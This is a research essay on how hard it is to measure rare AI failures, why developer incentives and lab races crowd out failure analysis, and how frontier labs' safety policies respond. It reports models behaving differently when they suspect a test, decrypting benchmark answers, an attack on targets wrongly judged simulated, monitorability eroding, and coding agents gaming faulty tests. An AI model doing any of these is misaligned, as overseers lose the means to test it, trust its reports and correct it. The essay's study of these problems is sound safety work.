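Later work has found a similar problem with rare failures in language models. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared a model with a version given further training on secure examples. Two thousand runs of each typically produced no failures, but a much larger and more expensive sample showed that the further training had made failures rarer. A team that could afford only the smaller sample would have had no evidence that its safety work had achieved anything.

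Test prompts also differ from real ones, which adds to the uncertainty. Kaur compared the wording of two well-known sets of harmful requests with 9,089 queries from real users. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This is partly by design, since the tests imitate attackers and most users aren't attackers. No one knows whether the test prompts resemble real attacks, because there is no large public collection of real attacks for comparison.

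### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. In December 2026, UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Considering the possibility is weaker than believing it, and a model may behave the same whether or not it suspects a test. But the finding makes an evaluation that finds no problems harder to interpret, because it may show only how the model behaves when it suspects a test.

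Suppose, as a worst case, that a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and that it suspects one in 96% of test conversations. If a team runs 30,000 test conversations and finds no failures, only 1,200 of them provide evidence about how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. The team might think it had ruled out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for those conditions, but it could only rule out a rate of 1 in 400.

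Even the 1,200 may be too many, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. One reason to expect this comes from 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the AISI findings. It reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the findings, that several properties that let monitors catch a model are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

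Evidence is mixed on how much models change their behaviour when they suspect they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The comparison used a single task, the work took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

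*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models studied at OpenAI behaved less safely in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured improved its results when the description was correct and worsened them when the description was wrong. The two studies may be compatible, since peralice's added line mentioned agent behaviour, which was a hint about the test's purpose. If so, a model guessing the purpose of a test is a bigger concern for teams than a model recognising that it is being tested.

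Anthropic tries to measure how awareness of being tested influences a model by examining the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction, so readers can't correct the test results for it.

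The same doubt affects claims of progress. After the hacking incident, Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but they disagree about whether to credit better training or the newer models' awareness of being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Bad results are also hard to interpret. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because a model that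 wrongly concludes that people are simulated can hurt them just as badly.

A model that recognises a test can also inflate its success score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model identified the web-search benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. But live use tends to expose an inflated success score quickly. If the refund agent completes a far smaller share of requests than it did in testing, the shop will notice within days, but it might take months to notice an occasional payment to an impostor.

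### Estimating rare failures from small samples

Researchers have tried to get more information out of each test. A prompt that fails to produce harmful output once may still have a small chance of producing it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures that chance for every prompt in a test set, then looks at how quickly it rises among the riskiest prompts. In a set of 1,000, for example, it compares the riskiest 1% with the riskiest 0.1%. The method then extends the trend to prompts so rare that a team would expect to see only one in 100,000.

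Jones and colleagues convert each prompt's probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies rare, extreme events, suggests that for the riskiest prompts the score should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

They tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 prompts to predict the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across a wider set of conditions, the average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler statistical method. The forecasts were too low, and so falsely reassuring, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

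A factor of 50 is a large error, but even a rough warning may justify more testing before launch. The bigger limitation is that the method assumes future prompts will resemble the test prompts. Attackers change their prompts when one approach fails, and customers find new uses for a product. The researchers also extended their forecasts by at most a factor of 1,000, and in most experiments they measured the probability of one specified harmful sentence, which takes little compute. When they checked for harmful answers in any wording, they had to sample at least 100 outputs for each of 10,000 prompts, for a total of at least a million outputs, far more than the 30,000 trials that already seemed like a lot.

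The forecasts can also help direct automated red teaming, in which one model writes attacks on another. A tester with a fixed budget may have to choose between many attacks from a cheap model and fewer from an expensive one. Using the forecasts, Jones and colleagues picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. Their accuracy rose to 79% when the options differed by more than a factor of 100.

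Skilled red teaming can provide evidence much more efficiently than a fixed list of prompts. In an example from Kaur, a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. If it fails to break a model, that single result is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean test prompts would be for a 1-in-1,000 failure. However, the tester has to estimate those two percentages by trying the campaign on models already known to be unsafe and on acceptable ones. A campaign also counts as one trial however many prompts it contains, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones. A successful attack shows that a failure is possible, but not how often ordinary users will encounter it.

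Other methods try to make failures more common during testing, then work back to their normal rate. The ALE method reverses the effect of a model's further training until failures appear often enough to count, then estimates the original rate. It needs access to the models' raw output scores, which a product team renting a model may not have. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses the fact that failures cluster, so a tester who samples more heavily where they occur needs fewer runs. Its experiments tested three small models on school mathematics problems, which have known answers, but deciding whether a refund was proper may take judgement.

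*PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for generating realistic examples of a rare behaviour. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline that samples repeatedly to collect examples of the behaviour, then trains the model on them. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs, collecting 100 examples this way would take about a million runs.

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes an attempt to make tests more like real use. Researchers take past conversations with users, remove identifying details and use them to simulate how a new model would behave after release. These conversations are less likely to look like tests, and they include requests that no test writer would have invented. The refund team could do the same with last month's customer messages and a simulated payment system. But a replay of 1,000 conversations would still have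 about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations.

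## How pay, ownership and deadlines steer developers toward measured goals

Failure analysis often produces nothing countable, so an employer who rewards countable results will tend to get less of it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modeled how strong this effect can be when a worker's tasks compete for the same hours. Interviews with AI developers support part of their account, though the interviews deal more with engineering costs, deadlines and ownership than with pay.

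### Two tasks and one bonus

In the model, a worker decides how much effort to put into each of two tasks. The employer can't observe the effort itself, only a measure of the results, x₁ for the first task and x₂ for the second. It pays

pay = b + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂

where b is a fixed wage and a₁ and a₂ are the rewards for each unit of measured result. In the simplest version, an hour of effort adds one unit to the measure, apart from luck, and an hour on either task is equally tiring. The worker keeps adding hours to a task until the reward for one more no longer exceeds the cost of working it. That cost is the same for both tasks, so the worker will put time into both only if

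a₁ = a₂

If an extra hour on the first task earns more than an extra hour on the second, the worker can raise their pay by moving time to the first task without making the week any harder. If the employer has no measure of the second task, it can't reward extra work on it, so the worker will do both only if extra work on the first task also goes unrewarded. An employer who needs both tasks may therefore do best to pay a flat wage, even when it can measure the first task perfectly.

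People on a flat wage still work in this model because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people like working up to a point and, within that limit, don't mind which task they do. Suppose a salaried engineer on the refund team works 40 hours a week and, at the manager's request, spends 25 of them raising the completion rate and 15 trying to make the agent pay the wrong people. The shop then introduces a bonus that averages $10 for each hour spent on the completion rate. The engineer could earn another $150 a week by moving those 15 hours to the completion rate, so in the model the engineer moves all of them. The shop now pays $400 a week in bonuses for the same 40 hours of work and gets no failure analysis.

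Real engineers would probably shift less abruptly, partly because the first hours spent on a metric usually raise it more than the last. Suppose the measured result on each task grows with the square root of the hours, h. The engineer then stops moving hours when one more would earn the same on either task:

a₁ / (2√h₁) = a₂ / (2√h₂), so h₁ / h₂ = (a₁ / a₂)²

If completion work earns twice the reward of failure analysis, it gets 32 of the 40 hours and failure analysis gets 8. At three times the reward, the split is 36 and 4. If failure analysis earns nothing, it still gets no hours.

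Holmstrom and Milgrom also derived the best reward for the measured task when the employer can't measure the other one. Leaving out luck in the measure, their result comes to

a₁ = B₁ − kB₂

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of one more hour on each task, and k is the number of hours the worker drops from the second task for each hour added to the first. Say an hour of completion work is worth $100 to the shop and an hour of failure analysis is worth $150. The best reward is $100 an hour if k is 0, $25 if k is 0.5, and nothing if k is two-thirds.

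The value of k can also be negative, because some work makes other work easier. An engineer who reads 200 transcripts to learn why requests fail has already done much of the reading needed to spot wrongful payments. If k is −0.2, the best reward rises to $130. A completion bonus therefore does the most damage when the two kinds of work compete for an engineer's time and little of that time serves both.

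A launch date is even easier to measure than a completion rate. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that home remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are frequent and disruptive. They argue this is because homeowners can't measure things like attention to detail, which a contractor would neglect if rewarded only for speed. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality, and their contracts often reward punctuality. By the same reasoning, a company that rewards its team for launching on time, perhaps because a rival is about to launch, needs some way to check what the team skipped.

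The evidence Holmstrom and Milgrom cite comes from businesses such as electronics sales and fast food, and many engineers' pay may not depend on a completion rate. But promotion and praise can have the same effect as a bonus if managers base them on the results they can see.

### Why prevention earns little credit

Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, explain how a team can drift away from prevention even when no bonus encourages it. They drew on more than a dozen case studies of companies in industries such as semiconductors, cars and oil. In their account, a team's output depends on how many hours it works and how much it produces per hour, which is its capability. Training, maintenance and fixing the causes of defects build capability, which decays if the team neglects them. Because the decay is slow, a team that skips this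 work gets more done at first.

Suppose the shop's engineers work a total of 100 hours a week and spend 20 of them maintaining their tests, documentation and monitoring. The other 80 hours produce 80 units of work. If the engineers drop the upkeep, output rises to 100. If capability then falls by 5% a week, output is still about 81 after four weeks, but after five it is 77, below where it started. A team that drops upkeep four weeks before launch will therefore look more productive until launch.

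Managers can easily misjudge what pressure on staff achieves. In an example from Repenning and Sterman, managers press staff for six more productive hours per person each week. People find two hours by cutting breaks and web browsing, and take the other four from training and improvement. The managers see a gain of six hours and conclude that the staff had been slacking, which overstates the effect of the pressure on effort by a factor of three. When output later falls, they apply more pressure.

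According to the article, most organisations reward last-minute rescues more than the work that prevents crises, and the rescuers rise into senior management and promote people like themselves. One project leader attributed their career to delivering programmes under pressure. People also learn to hide problems. Engineers at one company called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone concealed known defects, hoping someone else's would come to light first.

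An engineer on the refund team who closes the gap that would have let impostors collect money has no record of the losses avoided. A colleague who spends a weekend recovering $40,000 from impostors after launch can show the manager that figure. The first engineer did more for the shop, but the manager would have to imagine losses that never happened to recognize this.

Repenning and Sterman did not study AI, and their theory began with two improvement programmes at one carmaker. Neglect may be easier to sustain in AI products than in factories. A machine that nobody maintains eventually stops the production line, so the people who skipped the maintenance have to deal with the consequences. The cost of a wrongful refund may fall on the finance department, or on a customer whose account someone else used, and the engineers may never hear of it. Repenning still finds the pattern in companies.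 MIT Sloan's *What is a firefighting trap?* describes undocumented fixes that accumulate as new projects start, until teams spend evenings and weekends on crises.

### What IBM's developers put first

*The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 35 IBM developers from different product teams about how they handle the risks of the agents they build. Each developer first filled in a questionnaire about which risks were relevant to their product. In an interview of about an hour, they ranked five of those risks by importance and explained the order. They then chose one risk their team had tried to reduce and drew a diagram with the risk in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Between these, they added the team's controls, which were the measures it had taken to block a cause or soften a consequence.

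The table shows how many developers mentioned each main reason for ranking a risk higher and each main obstacle to dealing with it.

| Theme | Developers, out of 35 |
|---|---|
| **Reasons to rank a risk higher** | |
| It threatens the quality of the agent's work | 14 |
| It threatens user adoption | 13 |
| It could cause serious failures in live use | 12 |
| It could break a law or regulation | 11 |
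| It affects clients' concerns or business goals | 9 |
| **Obstacles to reducing risks** | |
| Engineering cost | 22 |
| Unclear or outside ownership | 15 |
| Lost agent performance | 12 |
| Competing business priorities | 10 |
| Time pressure | 9 |

Most of the reasons in the top half concern things that a product team or its managers already watch. One developer thought of risks mainly as things that "would inhibit function". Another put off dealing with the risk that attackers might exploit users' trust in the agent, because it came much later on the product's road map. A kind of failure can also move up the list when a client asks about it. One developer prioritized keeping personal data away from outside tools because clients always worried about that, but the developers as a group paid less attention to users' privacy in general or to job losses.

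This fits the two-task model fairly well, since fixing a failure that lowers a success metric also earns the reward for raising that metric.

A finding by Lee and colleagues complicates this account. Nine developers considered how hard a risk would be to reduce, and they gave higher priority to risks whose remedies were poorly understood and lower priority to those with straightforward fixes. One developer prioritised leaks of proprietary data because an agent could leak in many unpredictable ways and nobody fully understood how to stop it. If developers simply favoured work with visible results, one would expect the opposite order, because an easy fix quickly gives a team something to report.

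Three explanations could reconcile the two. Developers in the exercise ranked risks by importance, and a developer can rank a risk first and still spend the week on something else. A risk with a known fix may also rank low because the team has already dealt with it. And developers who feel free to follow their own judgement may behave like the salaried worker in the model, who will do either task. The finding rests on one theme and a single quoted developer, so it is limited evidence of how often developers actually spend their time on hard problems.

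Fourteen developers gave a risk lower priority when they trusted their agent's underlying model, tools or design. This can sensibly save time, but it depends on evidence that teams often lack. One of the 14 was less concerned about invented tool calls because the team's agents "don't hallucinate anymore". If such failures are rare, it would take thousands of trials to support that claim.

Engineering work was by far the most common obstacle to adding safeguards. Each safeguard adds instructions, access rules or checks to an already complicated system, and someone has to maintain it as attacks change. A team can estimate that work before it starts, but the benefit is preventing a failure that might never have happened. Some teams put off new safeguards because products and models changed faster than the teams could evaluate the safeguards.

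The counts show only how many people raised a theme in conversation. Nine mentioned time pressure, but the other 26 may also have been short of time. All 35 worked for one company, which had an AI ethics board and tools for overseeing its AI systems, and all had already worked on reducing risks. Developers elsewhere may do less of this work. The interview questions did not cover pay, so the study can't show whether bonuses or promotions influenced anyone's choices.

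### Safeguards that make the agent less useful

The IBM developers often reduced risks by making their agents less autonomous or less flexible. Fifteen limited how freely the agent could adapt, for example by fixing its steps or the format of its answers. Eight restricted its tools and surroundings, seven required a person to approve or revise its actions, and five gave it narrower or easier goals. One developer replaced keyword search with an agent because an agent could adapt to unexpected questions, then turned the agent into a predefined workflow to make it more predictable. Another said about restricting an agent's tools: "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is".

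This creates a conflict that more staff would not resolve. Suppose the shop requires a person to approve every refund above $50, and 30% of requests exceed that amount. If the agent used to complete 80% of requests of every size, and the shop counts only those it completes alone, its completion rate falls to 56%. An engineer with a completion bonus would lose money by adding the approval step, even if it took no time to build. In the two-task model, this kind of failure analysis has a negative reward.

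Some of that conflict comes from how the shop defines success. If it counted a correct referral to a person as a completed request, the approval step would no longer lower the score, though staff would still have to handle the referrals. Other safeguards have little effect on the customer. Some IBM developers made their agents' actions reversible, and nine controlled the data and tools an agent could use, sometimes by giving it only the access its user already had.

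Developers also doubted whether their safeguards worked. Fourteen of the 35 checked the agent's actions, often by having another model review them, but 17 worried that controls were inconsistent, in many cases because the controls also relied on language models. Ten lacked good ways to assess risks. A developer who asks for two weeks to build a safeguard may therefore have to admit that it will slow the agent down and that the team can't show how many failures it will prevent.

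### Who owns the failure

Fifteen of the IBM developers described limited ownership of a risk, either because another team had built the component or because they saw it as someone else's job. One considered reproducibility a technical duty but said that failures beyond that were the organisation's responsibility and regulation was "not really my concern". Another found a vulnerability in a different team's tool. That team didn't consider it a priority, so the developer's own team had to work around it.

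In a version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model with two workers, the employer does best to make one person responsible for each task, giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the hard-to-measure tasks to the other, with weaker ones. For the refund team, that would mean paying one engineer a completion bonus and having another look for wrongful payments on a flat salary, so that the second no longer loses money by doing the job well.

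The arrangement helps only if someone acts on what the second engineer finds, and companies that created separate roles for AI ethics have struggled with this. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at technology companies or had done so within the previous three years. They had little authority over products, depended on support from senior leaders, and found it hard to persuade product teams to act on harms that had not yet happened. Their goals also conflicted with the product teams' goals for features and launch dates.

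Earlier studies found much the same. According to Ahlawat and colleagues, a 2021 study by Rakova and colleagues identified weak, unaccountable decision-making and haphazard, reactive priorities as major obstacles to this work. In 2023, Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people trying to bring ethics into technology companies, and reported unstable teams, low priority for ethical concerns, and a gap between companies' stated principles and what they built.

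The ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed made more progress when they could present a concern as a matter of compliance or product quality. IBM's developers later gave similar reasons for ranking risks higher, so the two studies support each other, one with evidence from ethics staff and the other with evidence from developers. But staff can't make either argument about a harm that breaks no rule and doesn't make the product worse for its users. The ethics work that remains is narrow, as the study's title indicates. However, the study relies on people describing their own lack of power, and product managers might give a different account of the same disputes.

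### Awareness without action

If incentives and ownership are the main problem, we would expect developers to know about failures they don't work on. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, found something like this among people who build software on models trained by others. They interviewed 16 developers, surveyed 86 more and compared the developers' concerns with 874 reported AI incidents. Developers were generally well aware of failures such as data leaks and biased output, but their responses varied widely and were often inadequate, especially when preparing a project and choosing a model.

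Gao and colleagues attribute much of the problem to a lack of guidance. Developers had few concrete policies, poor documentation for the models they used and no standard benchmarks for many of the failures that worried them. This differs from the explanation in the two-task model. A developer who doesn't know how to test a model for data leaks may skip the test even if they have time and their manager would welcome the result. At IBM, nine developers likewise said that agents were too new for their organisation to have established practices or clear responsibilities.

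The two explanations call for different remedies. A good checklist should change what developers do if they mainly lack knowledge, but if the work earns them nothing, they will probably fill it in quickly and go back to improving the completion rate. A team can have both problems, and a missing benchmark contributes to both. Without a benchmark, the developer doesn't know how to do the work, and the manager has no measure for rewarding it.

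Gao and colleagues drew on a broader group than the IBM study. They recruited most of their interviewees through Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and their survey respondents through a paid research site. But about half of the survey respondents had worked on five or fewer AI projects, and both studies rely on what people say about their own work. Neither study recorded the hours spent on failure analysis.

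*Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025), a smaller study, contains the clearest complaints about speed. Nine practitioners discussed bias in AI systems and described organisational pressure to put speed and efficiency ahead of ethical reflection. Some had to justify work on fairness in workplaces where deadlines, budgets and performance metrics dominated. Many wanted common standards from government, which would give teams a fixed requirement to plan around.

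Malone-Gawu's results agree with the other interviews but add limited independent support, because the study covered only nine people and started from the premise that institutions favour efficiency over fairness. Bias also fits the theory poorly, since researchers have developed many ways to measure it. Measurability alone doesn't attract effort, because a team can have a fairness metric and still neglect it if nobody's target includes it.

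### AI agents as developers

AI agents now write code in teams, and they can favour a score over a rule even though they have no salary or career. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions told agents not to tamper with the tests or write code that recognised specific test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Breaking these rules to pass the faulty test counted as cheating. On the refund project, the equivalent would be code that recognises a test customer's order number and approves the refund.

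Vaid used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, for most of the experiments. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Of the single agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence.

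Seeing a teammate's cheat accepted had a larger effect. Among agents whose record showed an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat only partly prevented this. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated.

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying, which may both be right. Agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission, and they often cited it in their written reasoning. They can also learn from the record how to pass a test that can't be passed honestly, which would explain why they copied even rejected cheats. If the second explanation matters, a team that catches a cheat should consider removing it from the files its other agents read, though Vaid has not tested whether this works.

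Warnings from honest agents worked much better when they came early. After an agent posted a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule, 20% of its teammates cheated if the record had not yet labelled the cheat, compared with 82% if the record had already labelled it as acceptable. The ethics staff in the earlier interviews faced a similar difficulty when they raised concerns about a product that already had a launch date.

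The behaviour varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that in another study an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the setting. The experiments also used only programming problems with a test that honest code could not pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Honest code can pass most tests in a real project, so agents there would have fewer reasons to start cheating.

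The labels in these experiments also repeated an old problem, because they gave no credit for preventing failure. The system marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and as rejected otherwise, so an agent that wrote correct code or reported the faulty test got the worse label. When the record showed six honest teammates rejected this way, 14% of agents cheated, while none did when the record was empty. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, which would let correct code through and stop code written only to pass the visible tests. But an agent that stopped work to report a faulty test would still get no credit unless the system had a label for that too.

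## How competition and investors affect the balance

A lab that rewards its engineers for failure analysis could still cut that work because a rival might release first. Researchers have modelled this pressure as a race, and OpenAI and Anthropic both address it in their safety policies. Business customers can push labs to do more failure analysis because they don't want products that break, but they have less reason to act on harm to other people.

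### How caution costs a team its place

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first, so taking more precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

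A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In one example, two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows how capable either team is. If both take full precautions, each wins half the time and the winner always avoids disaster, so each team's expected payoff is 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its payoff to about 0.54. The other team has the same reason to cut, and once both are at 0.9, each has an expected payoff of only 0.45. Each team still benefits from small further cuts until both reach 0.5, where neither gains by changing its safety alone. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, half of what it would be with full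 precautions.

The general result comes from comparing what a small cut gains with what it costs. Lowering safety by ε raises a team's chance of winning by about ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to the team than letting a rival win. The cost is the extra risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n with n teams. The two balance when

s = µ / (en)

or at full safety if that number exceeds 1. With five teams instead of two, safety in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Each team would have won only a fifth of the time anyway, so it has less to lose by taking risks.

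Knowledge changes the result too. This table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to the same case, with µ = 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

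When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take more risk. When everyone's capability is public, the size of the leader's lead limits how much safety it chooses. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, because at any higher level the second team would gain by cutting precautions to overtake it.

Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, but Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when capability matters much more than precautions and each team knows only its own capability. When the relative importance of capability (µ) is 6 and the enmity between teams (e) is 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

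These percentages follow from the chosen values and are not forecasts. The model assumes that there is a single prize and that every precaution slows a team down. In practice, many suppliers can sell refund agents at once, and some failure analysis, such as reading transcripts, also helps raise the completion rate. The argument applies best to a frontier lab that expects a large advantage from being first and is considering a precaution that would not improve its product.

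### Dividing a fixed budget between speed and safety

A 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues more closely resembles a lab's budget decision. As Gan describes it, firms choose once how to divide their resources between speed and safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises the main result: fragmentation shifts a fixed pool of industry resources toward speed. If the staff and chips now held by three labs were split among ten, the total would stay the same, but more of it would go toward finishing first. In the earlier model, adding teams also added chances of a high capability. Holding total resources fixed makes it easier to see how competition affects the division of effort.

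Neither model lets firms watch each other and respond over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) does. It models two profit-maximising firms that continually choose a development speed, from a complete pause to a maximum. Once the more advanced firm's capability passes a safety threshold, which rises over time, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In one outcome the paper describes, equally advanced firms pause when they are slightly above the threshold but race when they are far above it. Each further step adds the same risk as the one before or less, so firms far above the threshold may gain little by holding back. A race remains possible even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

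Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance about capabilities was safer, but the teams in their model choose only once and can't make agreements. In a two-firm model by Fudenberg and Koh, as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarises it, hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to sustain a slower pace. Firms that can respond to each other need to see whether the other has kept to that pace. Publishing capabilities could therefore intensify a race between labs that have no agreement, but help labs that have one to keep it.

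Some experimental evidence suggests that being behind encourages risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people often chose unsafe development, which was faster and paid more, even in the condition where the private risk could reach 90%. The participants played a simplified game without colleagues, customers or a reputation to protect, so the experiment is better evidence of the temptation to take risks than of how often a lab would take them.

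Gan points out that a lab could also do more safety work without slowing its research by taking computing power from the share that serves customers. In Gan's main scenario, customers give up services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during a period of rapid progress, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. Those probabilities are assumptions about one scenario, but the mechanism is plausible. The lab keeps its place in the research race but loses revenue, which may be hard to accept if it needs that revenue to buy chips.

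### What a rival's behaviour changes in a safety policy

In an April 2025 update to its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier lab releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI reasons that the rival's release would already have raised the risk to the world, which limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it.

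A rival's carelessness is a better reason to relax some safeguards than others. If a rival's model already gives criminals working attack code, refusing to provide the same code may only send them to the rival. But a model that escapes its developer's control adds its own danger no matter how many unsafe models already exist, so a rival's carelessness is a weak reason to relax safeguards against escape.

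According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that pledge when it revised the policy on 24 February 2026. One executive told TIME that it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead," as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

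Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem." Anthropic argues that if one lab paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the more responsible labs would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

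The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans, which don't depend on what its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The gap between the plans and the recommendations is small for models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, and Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommendation for these models. The gap is wider for models that could help experts develop new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that the industry make even well-resourced attackers unlikely to get past the safeguards or steal such a model. For its own models, it promises protections at least as strong as its existing ones, applied to more kinds of request.

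An appendix on competitors, listed in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), makes some commitments conditional on what other developers do. Anthropic aims to follow the industry recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Sorta Calls for Pause on AI Development* reports that Anthropic similarly expected to slow down or stop temporarily if other developers near the frontier also did so "in a verifiable manner."

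OpenAI may lower its own standard if a rival behaves badly, while Anthropic would do more than it already plans to if rivals behaved well. A lab under commercial pressure might find it easier to prove that one rival has released an unsafe system than to prove that every relevant rival is being careful. Anthropic's stronger commitments may therefore rarely take effect unless labs or governments build a way to check how rivals behave.

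One lab's caution reduces the risk of disaster much more when it has fewer close rivals. In the two-team example, suppose one team commits to full precautions and the other believes it. The second team then faces less pressure, and its best choice is a safety level of about 0.82. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%, and the first team's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33. With four rivals, the same commitment lowers the chance of disaster only from 80% to about 75%, because the others still race each other and the cautious team almost never wins.

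Several labs are close to the frontier, so the five-team case is probably the better comparison. It supports Anthropic's view that acting alone would achieve little, but not the stronger claim that pausing alone could make the world less safe. That claim holds only if the lab that pauses takes something valuable out of the race, such as safety research that the other labs would have used. Anthropic believes its own pause would do this, but a lab that wants to keep going has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

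### What Anthropic tells investors

Outside investors will have limited power to order Anthropic to move faster. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1*, a company owned by the co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the board. Investors can still sell their shares or decline to finance more computing power, so the company has to explain why caution might cost them money.

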